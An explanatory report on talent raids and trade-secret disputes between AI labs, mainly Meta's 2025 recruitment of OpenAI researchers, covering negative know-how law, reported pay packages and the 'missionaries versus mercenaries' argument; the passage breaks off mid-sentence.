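# Talent Raids and Trade-Secret Lawsuits Between AI Labs, and Their Effect on Trust

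## What does an AI lab lose when a researcher leaves for a rival?

AI labs, the companies that design and train large AI models, recruit many of their senior researchers from one another. Most of these moves attract no public comment, but since 2025 a few have led to public insults and lawsuits. Some of these disputes followed a talent raid, in which a lab recruits several employees from one rival within a short time, usually by approaching them directly and offering unusually high pay.

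Five labs are central to this market. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds its own AI models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders were not taking the safety of the technology seriously.

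The most obvious loss when a researcher leaves for a rival is the work that person would have done next. The lab also loses some of its lead, because the researcher brings knowledge to the rival, even though the lab still knows everything it did before.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, methods become nearly three times as efficient in a year, and a lab six months ahead would need about 40 percent less computing power for the same result. No single recruit carries that much, and part of the gain came from published work that every lab could read. But the methods are often compact enough for one person to carry.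 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has spoken of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*). He was warning about foreign spies and asking for government help, so the figure is more rhetoric than estimate, but a departing researcher could take a secret that small as easily as a spy could.

### Skill, memory and files

A researcher who resigns takes general skills, such as knowing how to design an experiment, how to tell a real improvement from noise, and what to check when a training run goes wrong. Hrdy (2019) explains in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* that courts in all fifty US states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as the employer's secret.

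The researcher also remembers which methods worked at the old lab and which took months and failed. What a researcher carries in the head is usually called "know-how", to distinguish it from files and code. Researchers sometimes take files too, copying source code, slides, or internal documents to a laptop or a personal cloud account. Unlike remembering, copying tends to leave a trace in a log.

What a researcher remembers matters even when nobody copies anything. Suppose an engineer at Lab A spends six weeks and $10 million of computing time on a new training method. It works on small models but fails on a large one, so Lab A drops it. The engineer then moves to Lab B, returning her laptop and taking no documents. In her second week, her new colleagues list three methods they might try on the same problem, including the failed one, and she tells them she wouldn't bother with it.

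If Lab B would certainly have run that test, her remark saves it $10 million and six weeks. Suppose instead that exactly one of the three methods works, and that the team would have tested them in random order until it found the right one. That takes two tests on average. Ruling out one dead end reduces the average to one and a half, so her remark saves half a test, or $5 million and three weeks. Either way, Lab A has lost no document and will probably never learn what she said. She could have had the same effect without making the remark, by arguing for one of the other methods without giving her reasons.

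### The Defend Trade Secrets Act

Whether Lab A could sue depends largely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The full definition in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers almost any kind of business, scientific or engineering information, including methods, processes and code, however it is stored. The litigator Maxwell Pritt points out that information held only in someone's memory can therefore qualify.

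The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The Act does not list them, but its wording closely follows an older model law for the states, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (1985). The drafters' comments on that law give examples, such as telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it, and controlling who enters the plant. Courts do not expect extreme or ruinously expensive precautions, but they may refuse protection to a company that has carelessly disclosed the information, for instance in a trade journal.

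Even ordinary precautions are awkward for an AI lab, because its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore centre their advice on compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that fewer people have the whole of it. At the strictest levels this includes limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would change a lab's daily work. A talent raid weakens this defence, because a rival that hires five members of one team may be able to combine what each of them knows.

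Owning a secret is only half of a claim. The owner must also show misappropriation, which takes three forms:

- acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means;
- disclosing it without the owner's consent;
- using it without the owner's consent.

Liability for disclosing or using a secret also generally requires that the person used improper means or had reason to know that the secret was wrongly obtained or passed on, for example because it came from someone with a duty to keep it. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. Working out the secret independently or taking apart a lawfully bought product is not improper.

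An engineer who secretly copies source code before resigning puts herself at legal risk, but her new employer may know nothing about the copying. Judge Rita Lin considered the employer's liability in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which gives tentative views on xAI's claims against OpenAI. Lin wrote that holding a company liable whenever a recruit had taken files without its knowledge, and nobody had used them in the new job, would put the law "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

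A successful plaintiff can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a court may add up to twice the damages. A plaintiff that sues in bad faith may have to pay the defendant's legal fees. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison for an individual. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual-property agency, publishes the full text of the relevant chapter of the US Code.

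### Can a remembered failure be a secret?

Lab A's engineer took no files, so the lab's case would rest on knowledge of what does not work, which lawyers call negative know-how. For much of the twentieth century, such a case would have been hopeless. *Severed Knowledge* (2025), a survey of the cases by the law firm Jones Day, describes how the law changed. An influential 1939 statement of the law protected only secrets in active use, which excluded abandoned methods. The model law of 1979 dropped that condition, and its drafters noted that costly research proving a process will not work could be of great value to a competitor.

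Courts have since given some protection to knowledge of what doesn't work. In 2002 a Connecticut court stopped an Avery Dennison employee from joining a competitor in writing instruments, partly because the employee knew about "dead ends" in Avery Dennison's product testing. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a $70 million verdict for CardiAQ, a developer of heart valves, in a case that depended partly on lessons from abandoned designs. But the defendant was a business partner that had signed a confidentiality agreement, so the verdict is a poor guide to what happens when an employee changes jobs. In 2018, in the driverless-car case between Waymo and Uber, Judge William Alsup accepted that a company might use such a secret by "taking its lesson to avoid developing apparently fruitless technology", which is very nearly what Lab B did.

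Damages in these cases can cover the "head start" that the defendant gained by skipping failed experiments, so Lab A could in principle ask for the $5 million or $10 million. But its claim would be hard to prove. Judges often want more detail about negative know-how than about other secrets, and one California court threw out a claim to "positive and negative learnings" as too vague. According to Jones Day, plaintiffs do better when they can point to specific documents that record the failure. Lab A may well have such records, but it would still have to show that Lab B's choice of method came from them.

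Protecting failed results as trade secrets also raises a difficulty of principle, which Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret* illustrates with Thomas Edison's supposed 10,000 failed light bulbs. If Edison's assistant joins a competitor, must the assistant try all 10,000 again, despite being unable to forget the results? Hrdy finds an underlying paradox in that employers may share secrets with staff without losing protection, yet the same information loses protection once it becomes part of an employee's general knowledge and skill. In her account, many courts ignore the second rule. They treat information as secret if nobody outside the company knew it, even where the employee needs it to keep working in the profession.

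The engineer's position depends a good deal on where she works, and in California it is strong. Mann-O'Halloran and Miller's *As A Reminder That California Has Rejected The Doctrine Of Inevitable Disclosure* describes a 2020 appeal in which a start-up called Hooked Media sued Apple after Apple hired three of its people, including two engineers. Within weeks, one of the recruits had produced a detailed plan for a system much like Hooked's, and an expert found the two companies' source code similar. Hooked still lost, because the court thought the evidence suggested only that the engineers had drawn on knowledge and skills from their old job, which California allows. Since even a detailed plan was not enough for Hooked to win, a former employer is very unlikely to win over a remark like "I wouldn't bother with that one".

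### Why California labs sue over secrets

In many places an employer can use a contract term called a non-compete to bar an employee from joining a competitor for a time after leaving. California, where all five of the big labs employ researchers, voids nearly all non-competes. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, applies to any non-compete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored", with exceptions mostly for owners selling a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed in other states, and an employee subject to a void clause can sue for damages and legal fees, according to Nixon Peabody's *California strengthens its ban on non-compete agreements* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes for employees nationwide, but that attempt has failed for the foreseeable future, according to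 ArentFox Schiff's *2025 Trade Secrets End of the Year Report*, so the rules still differ from state to state.

Employers have also asked judges to block an employee's move to a competitor by arguing "inevitable disclosure", which holds that a person who knows a company's secrets cannot help using them there. The argument helped Avery Dennison in Connecticut, but it fails in California. In *Bayer Corp. v. Roche Molecular Systems, Inc*, Alsup (1999) refused to keep an employee from working for a competitor and instead ordered periodic checks on the secrets. A state appeals court also rejected the doctrine in 2002, calling it an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete" (quoted by FindLaw). Under the federal Act, a judge likewise may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person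 knows".

A California lab can still enforce a confidentiality agreement. A no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to recruit or hire each other's staff, raises antitrust problems. That mainly leaves the trade-secret suit, which trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler calls "one of the few levers left" in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Companies in all industries filed 1,552 such cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20 percent more than the year before and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect. Tishler notes that the one study to test directly whether California's ban on noncompete agreements explains the state's share of these cases found that the apparent link fades once the state's large population is taken into account.

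A trade-secret suit is a poor remedy for this loss because it works best against copied files, while a good part of what a lab fears losing is in researchers' heads, and California law mostly lets them take that knowledge to a rival. OpenAI relied on this when xAI sued it. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argues that "Mere access is not misuse" and that xAI's employees "have every right to go where they choose".

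### What labs tell each other on purpose

Labs also have reasons to share information with rivals deliberately. An information-sharing arrangement is a standing agreement or practice among rival labs to tell each other about risks, incidents, weaknesses or test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly for this. If Lab A discovers a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a weapon, and suspects that the same prompt would work on Lab B's model, a warning would let Lab B fix the fault before anyone exploits it. But Lab A would have to admit a weakness in its own product, and perhaps describe how its safeguards work, to a company that is trying to hire the people who built those safeguards.

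Contracts help somewhat, because a company can disclose a secret under controlled conditions and keep its legal protection. A company that discloses one carelessly may lose that protection. Hooked Media lost its claim over information about its engineering team because it had told Apple much of it even after Apple declined to sign a confidentiality agreement. An employee who calls a friend at the other lab is even less protected. The federal Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but that protection doesn't cover a friendly warning to a competitor.

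Firms still share information informally. Traditional theories predict that where the law protects secrets weakly, firms will overspend on secrecy and tell even their own staff only part of what they know. *Spill Your Trade Secrets* (Pedraza-Fariña, 2017) describes informal exchanges that are too common to fit that prediction. These exchanges require some confidence in the person receiving the information. Lab A can seldom check what Lab B does with a warning, just as it could seldom check what its former engineer said in her second week. It also has only Lab B's word that Lab B will return the favor when it finds something first.

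## What did Meta offer OpenAI's researchers in 2025, and who accepted?

In less than a week at the end of June 2025, news came out that ten researchers were leaving OpenAI for Meta. Labs had hired from one another for years, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) notes that OpenAI built its own staff partly with very large pay packages. But Meta was offering far more than the going rate, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached many of the candidates himself.

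### Meta's position that spring

Meta was behind its competitors, and its AI organisation was in some disorder. In April, the Associated Press reported that Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's AI research division, was stepping down (*Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach*, 2025). Meta's latest language model, Llama 4, had a tepid reception. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) attributes the hiring campaign largely to a need to catch up with OpenAI, Google and the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

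Meta first tried reorganising its AI staff, splitting them into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations in a memo of 27 May, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Five weeks later Zuckerberg announced a different structure under new leaders.

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Axios, reported that Meta's "laggard history in generative AI" had also made some candidates hesitate, which may be part of why the offers were so large. Researchers who left OpenAI for Meta were giving up the chance to work on a leading model and betting that Meta would eventually have one.

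### The Scale AI deal

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that labels training data for AI labs. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Some newspapers described the deal as a takeover, but most accounts, including *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025), give the stake as 49 percent. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, moved to Meta to lead a new team working on "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people.

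Meta's $14.3 billion also bought nearly half of Scale, a working business, so it was not simply the price of hiring Wang. Still, *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the investment as a way to lure Wang and members of his team. Scale also worked for Meta's competitors, and it lost some of them as customers after the deal.

Meta used a similar method to hire two other leaders, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Friedman had run GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, and Gross was chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded. The two also ran a venture capital firm, NFDG, which Zuckerberg agreed to acquire before hiring them.

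### Zuckerberg's approaches

Zuckerberg worked from a list of the researchers he wanted. He met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe and visited them at theirs, sometimes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later DeepLearning.AI article. Outlook Business reports that some offers were "exploding offers" that expired within days. Such a short deadline leaves a researcher's current employer little time to make a counter-offer.

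Besides pay, Zuckerberg offered computing power. Researchers need large numbers of chips to test ideas, and teams inside a lab compete for them. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, cites reports that some OpenAI staff wanted more computing power, and that Zuckerberg told candidates they need not worry about running out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* quotes a July interview in which he described having "the most compute per researcher" as an advantage in attracting people. Meta was then building a one-gigawatt cluster in Ohio called Prometheus, due in 2026.

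Well-known recruits also helped attract others. Amy Anton, a recruiter at Lightspeed Venture Partners who used to hire for Google DeepMind, compared the effect to a football team drafting a star quarterback. This helps explain why talent raids tend to take people in groups. After one person leaves a team, their colleagues are easier to recruit because they already know someone at the new lab and have one less reason to stay at the old one.

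### The recruits from OpenAI

Three of the ten researchers, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, ran OpenAI's Zurich office. They announced on 26 June that they were leaving together for Meta. Beyer was a co-author of the vision transformer, a widely used design for models that process images. OpenAI had poached the three from Google DeepMind the previous December (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*). Any know-how they brought from Google therefore reached Meta, by way of OpenAI, in little more than half a year.

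On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that he was founding Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer and Friedman in charge of products and applied research. It combined Meta's existing AI teams with a new lab to build the next generation of models, which he hoped would reach the frontier "in the next year or so". His memo listed eleven more recruits. Seven had worked at OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao. Including the three from OpenAI's Zurich office, Meta had recruited ten OpenAI researchers.

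Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google. Rae was a technical lead for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and Sun worked on Gemini. Joel Pobar came from Anthropic. The last of the eleven was Johan Schalkwyk, a speech-recognition specialist. Reports differ on whether he came from Google or from a start-up called Sesame.

Meta hired more researchers in July. Fortune (2025) carried Bloomberg's report that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, the head of Apple's team for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI features. Meta hired another OpenAI researcher, Yuanzhi Li, the same day. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung also joined Meta from OpenAI, where they had worked on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. By The American Bazaar's count, Zuckerberg hired more than 50 specialists over the summer from OpenAI,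 Google DeepMind, Apple, Anthropic and xAI.

Zhao was probably the most important of the OpenAI group. Zhao had worked at OpenAI since 2022 and had helped build ChatGPT's first training pipeline, the core training methods for GPT-4, and the "o" series of reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*. GDN Online reports that Zhao also helped build some of OpenAI's smaller models. On 25 July Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the new lab, to set its research agenda.

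Meta had not yet released a reasoning model when it hired Zhao, Wei and Chung. The three had seen from the inside how OpenAI built one, and presumably knew which attempts had failed. That knowledge could help Meta even if none of them copied a file.

In August Meta reorganised for the third time in about three months. Fortune (2025) describes four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure, whose leaders all reported to Wang. Zhao led the research group.

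### Where the $100 million figure came from

The best-known figure for Meta's offers came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In mid-June he said on his brother's podcast that Meta was making giant offers to many people on his team, with "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". Taken literally, the bonus and annual compensation would total more than $200 million in the first year. Altman added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far.

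Beyer, one of the few recruits to speak publicly about money, called the figure "fake news" when he announced his move. His denial is first-hand but covers only the three Zurich recruits. When someone online suggested that Altman had used the number to make other candidates feel that Meta was lowballing them, Beyer agreed that it had been "a brilliant move". Altman may only have been repeating what his staff told him, but the figure helped OpenAI, because anyone Meta offered $20 million would now wonder why it was not $100 million.

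At a staff meeting in late June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, did not deny that the company had made very large offers, but he objected to the suggestion that it was "doing this for every single person". The Verge obtained his remarks, which Shibu relays in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. According to The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025), the offers went to a small group of leaders. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired account that goes further, in which Bosworth said Meta had offered some new hires $100 million, though as total compensation.

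Bosworth had good reason to play the numbers down, because he was speaking to Meta employees, whose median pay the year before was $417,400. His concession that a few people were getting extraordinary offers is therefore better evidence than his complaint about Altman.

Wired, citing anonymous sources, reported that Meta's largest packages were worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some. It said Meta had made at least ten "staggeringly high" offers to OpenAI staff, though apparently none of the $300 million packages went to them. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that people had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages "all over the place", and Zuckerberg said in July that many of the numbers were inaccurate, but neither gave correct figures.

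Bloomberg first reported that Meta offered Pang tens of millions of dollars a year, and later put the offer at more than $200 million over several years. The reports are consistent, since $200 million spread evenly over four years is $50 million a year. By comparison, Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer and second-ranking executive, received $25.5 million in 2024, and none of the company's top executives had received $100 million in any of the previous three years.

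The largest reported offer came later, to Andrew Tulloch, who turned it down. Tulloch had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Entrepreneur, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Zuckerberg offered him as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years.

None of these figures comes from a published contract. It seems well established that Meta offered a few people more than $100 million in total, since both outside reporting and Bosworth's reported remarks support it. The claim that Meta offered many OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of that size rests on Altman's word. The terms that most of the OpenAI recruits accepted are unknown.

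### How a package without a signing bonus becomes a "$100 million offer"

Much of the disagreement could come from people describing the same kind of contract differently. Suppose Meta offers a researcher $200 million over four years, half of it in the first year, with no signing bonus. The salary is $500,000 a year, a little above the $480,000 that Lutz gives as the top base salary for a software engineer at Meta, and the rest is stock.

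| | Salary | Stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $0.5 million | $99.5 million | $100 million |
| Second to fourth years together | $1.5 million | $98.5 million | $100 million |
| All four years | $2 million | $198 million | $200 million |

The researcher tells a colleague that Meta is offering $100 million for the first year. By the time the story reaches the researcher's boss, it is a "$100 million offer", which people could easily assume is a signing bonus because the sum is so large and paid so early. Meta can truthfully answer that there is no signing bonus. Reporters will write "$50 million a year" if they hear the average, or "$200 million" if they hear the total.

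Altman's description would still be wrong about this contract, which has no signing bonus and drops to about $33 million a year after the first year, well below the "more than" $100 million he described.

Even the $200 million is only what the contract would be worth if nothing changed. Bloomberg reported that recruits received a salary, a signing bonus of unstated size, and Meta stock. The stock generally depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to vest (become the employee's property). Meta could also adjust payouts based on its share price. But Lutz writes that the stock often vested immediately. Terms may well have differed between recruits, and when the stock vests matters a great deal to someone who leaves early.

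In the example, suppose the first year's stock vests in four equal quarterly parts. A researcher who quits after seven months keeps two parts, worth $49.75 million together, and has earned about $300,000 in salary, for a total of roughly $50 million, a quarter of the headline figure. If no stock vested until the end of the first year, the same researcher would leave with only the salary. If Meta's share price fell by a fifth before any stock vested, a full first year would pay about $80 million.

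Meta could afford these offers. Paying 50 recruits $200 million each over four years, which it almost certainly did not do, would have cost $2.5 billion a year, and it planned to invest up to $72 billion in 2025. Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, argued that someone who raised Meta's profits by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. Meta's 2024 profit was $62.4 billion, so 10 percent would be more than $6 billion. But nobody could know in advance which recruit, if any, would do that, and Goldfarb said it was not obvious whether the recruits were overpaid or underpaid.

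### Who stayed and who left

Anton warned in July 2025 that public contests for expensive recruits can make existing staff feel undervalued, and that Meta might have trouble keeping people. The first departures came within weeks. The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* reports that Avi Verma, a recruit from OpenAI, withdrew before starting, and that Ethan Knight left after less than a month. Both went back to OpenAI, though accounts differ on whether Knight had come to Meta from there or from xAI. Some long-serving engineers also left, including Bert Maher, who joined Anthropic after twelve years at Meta, where he helped build PyTorch, a standard tool for training AI models.

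Meta apparently came close to losing Zhao, its chief scientist, too. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so, and that Meta responded by giving him that title. Stone replied that Zhao had been a co-founder of the lab and one of its leaders from the start. The Decoder points out that this does not contradict the report.

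Zhao's promotion gave Meta two chief AI scientists. The other was Yann LeCun, one of the founding figures of modern AI, who had joined in 2013 to direct its research. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to start a company, with Meta as a partner, that would build AI systems able to understand the physical world. According to Capital Brief, he left amid reports of tension inside Meta after it founded the superintelligence lab. LeCun said he left because an independent company would give the work a wider impact.

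Pang, one of the most expensive known hires of Meta's campaign, left after about seven months for OpenAI, the rival Meta had raided. OpenAI had recruited Pang aggressively for several months, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*.

Meta kept hiring. Tulloch eventually accepted and joined the superintelligence lab. By April 2026, five members of the founding group at Thinking Machines had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). In August Meta hired Luke Metz, whose career shows how small this market is. He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in early 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz would work under Wang, who still led Meta's AI work.

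Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) concluded that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some of them for OpenAI. The public record probably makes the team look less stable than it was, because the press covers researchers mainly when they change jobs. Few of the more than 50 hires have been named as leaving.

Fortune (2026) cites figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, showing that in 2025 Meta hired three AI researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic 22. Meta's workforce in these roles was therefore growing, despite the headlines about departures. But relative to its hiring, Meta lost more people than OpenAI did, even in the year of the raid, and far more than Anthropic. These ratios cover whole companies, so they don't show how many of the summer's recruits stayed in Wang's group.

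### What the team produced

Fried mentions several new models from Meta in the months before late August 2026. On 8 September, more than a year after Zuckerberg founded the new lab, Meta announced Muse, a family of open-source models together with an AI assistant. It is unclear from the launch how much of what the recruits learned at OpenAI went into the models.

Tulloch's departure became public the day after the launch. He had been putting off leaving until Muse was out, according to a person briefed on the matter (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

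## What did "missionaries versus mercenaries" mean, and does the evidence support it?

While Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers in June 2025, executives at the two companies argued about what kind of person would accept Meta's offers. Much of the argument took place in staff meetings and Slack messages, the contents of which reporters obtained within days.

### The exchange

Altman spoke first, on the podcast where he gave the $100 million figure. He said he respected Meta for "being aggressive" but expected its plan to fail. Wilkins, in *Desperate Zuckerberg Apparently Offering OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses*, quotes him as saying that copying OpenAI "basically never works", because the copier is always heading for where its competitor used to be. Altman also criticised Meta for making "a ton of upfront, guaranteed comp" the reason to join, according to TechRepublic's *Altman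 Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers*.

Bosworth answered at a Meta staff meeting on 26 June, saying, "Sam is just being dishonest here," according to Shibu. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a fuller version in which Bosworth added, "So it's just a lie." Bosworth said OpenAI's counter-offers were the reason more people had not joined Meta.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff two days later, on 28 June according to Ngo (2025), in *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*. He described feeling "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Quartz reports that the note said he and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" and looking for creative ways to reward its best staff. Another leader warned in the note that Meta would use OpenAI's upcoming week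 off to press people into deciding quickly and alone. But Chen also wrote, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI would not keep people "at the price of fairness to others".

Altman's memo followed on 30 June, the day Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. In it, he called Meta's conduct "somewhat distasteful". He admitted that Meta had hired "a few great people" but said it had missed its first choices and gone "quite far down their list". He wrote that the AI industry was mission-oriented on the whole, though there would always be some mercenaries, and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Jackson (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* that Altman also told staff in the memo that OpenAI was reviewing their pay and that its stock had "much, much more upside" than Meta's. Bosworth had spoken four days before the memo, so he was responding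 to the podcast rather than the slogan.

Altman's remark about the list is doubtful. OpenAI engineer Cheng Lu called the departures a "huge loss" in a tweet that has since disappeared, and expressed disappointment that OpenAI's leaders had not kept the people who left. Altman also joked in the memo that he had lost track of how many OpenAI staff Meta had tried to hire as its chief scientist, and less than four weeks later Meta gave that title to Zhao, one of those who had just left.

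### Where the phrase came from, and who else took it up

The contrast predates Altman's use of it. During the dot-com boom, the venture capitalist John Doerr told a San Francisco conference that missionaries, not mercenaries, led the truly great new companies, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Doerr was comparing founders who build a company to last with founders who build one to sell quickly. His missionaries recognised the importance of money but mainly wanted "to make meaning".

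Altman applied the words to employees, but they fit employees less well than founders. A founder who plans a quick sale treats the company as a means to something else. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta may keep working on the same problems for the same reasons, with more computing power and better pay.

A month later, Amodei took a harder line than Altman. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to a lab's mission. Anthropic assigns each recruit a pay level and does not negotiate it, and Amodei had told the whole company that he would not break this rule in response to Meta's offers. He argued that if Zuckerberg threw a dart at a dartboard and hit one employee's name, that was no reason to pay that person ten times more than an equally skilled colleague.

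Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was milder. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he called Meta's spending "probably rational", since the company was behind and had to do something, and accepted that labs must pay market rates. He thought that people who really believed in AGI's importance wanted to work at the frontier, where they could influence how the technology developed, and that Meta was not there. By that reasoning, a believer also has a reason to leave any lab that falls behind, including DeepMind.

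### A version that evidence could contradict

Altman did not say in his memo how to tell who is a missionary. If missionaries are just the people who stayed, the claim that missionaries stay is true by definition. To be testable, the claim has to be roughly that staff who believe in their lab's mission will stay when a rival offers more money, and that their lab will do better because of it.

A good test would measure people's belief in the mission before any offers arrived, then compare how believers and non-believers responded to similar offers. No public data of that kind exists. The available evidence is what the labs did about pay, what their executives said about refusals, and counts of who moved where.

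### OpenAI's pay response

OpenAI used money as well as its mission to retain staff. In August 2025, the day before it launched GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for about a third of the workforce, citing "movement in the market" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*). The award went to researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. NDTV reports about 1,000 recipients, with a few million dollars each for top researchers and hundreds of thousands for engineers. OpenAI would pay the award quarterly over two years, in stock, cash or both.

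The quarterly schedule gives people a reason to stay. An award of $4 million would arrive in eight payments of $500,000. If people who leave forfeit the rest, a researcher who quit after a year would give up $2 million, and a rival would have to offer that much more. But $4 million is much less than Meta's largest offers, so if anyone turned down $100 million, this award is unlikely to have been the main reason.

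In December OpenAI dropped a rule that new employees had to work for six months before any of their stock vested. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) relays the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the change would let new staff take risks without fear of losing their first shares if dismissed. New staff also lose less by quitting early, so the change probably helps recruiting more than retention.

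Stock pay was a much larger expense for OpenAI than the August award. It averaged $1.5 million for each of the company's roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). That comes to about $6 billion. TechSpot puts the projected cost at 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent for technology companies before they go public.

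These payments weaken the contrast with Meta, but they do not prove that OpenAI's staff lacked a sense of mission, since a company can pay believers well too. Altman explained the high pay in market terms that August, saying that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the few remaining ideas needed for superintelligence (Fortune, 2025).

The slogan was also useful to OpenAI as an employer. If a researcher who could get $10 million from Meta stays for $5 million because leaving would feel mercenary, OpenAI saves $5 million a year. Jackson objects that "when Meta dangles cash, it's mercenary; when OpenAI does, it's mission". OpenAI had itself poached the Zurich researchers from Google DeepMind. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* treats the promise of a pay review as an admission that the mission might no longer be enough.

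Altman partly answered this in the memo, which ACS quotes. He thought it important that "huge upside comes after huge success", so he objected to guaranteed money more than to money itself. Stock that becomes valuable only if the lab succeeds gives its owner a reason to help it succeed, but that incentive works just as well on a mercenary.

### The people who said no

The better defence of the slogan is that some people did turn down large sums. Amodei said he had talked to "plenty of people" at Anthropic who refused Meta's offers, including some who would not speak to Zuckerberg. He also said Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies. Zuckerberg's list of 30 June, with seven people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, is consistent with that. But Anthropic was a smaller company, and Amodei did not say how many offers its staff had received or how large they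 were.

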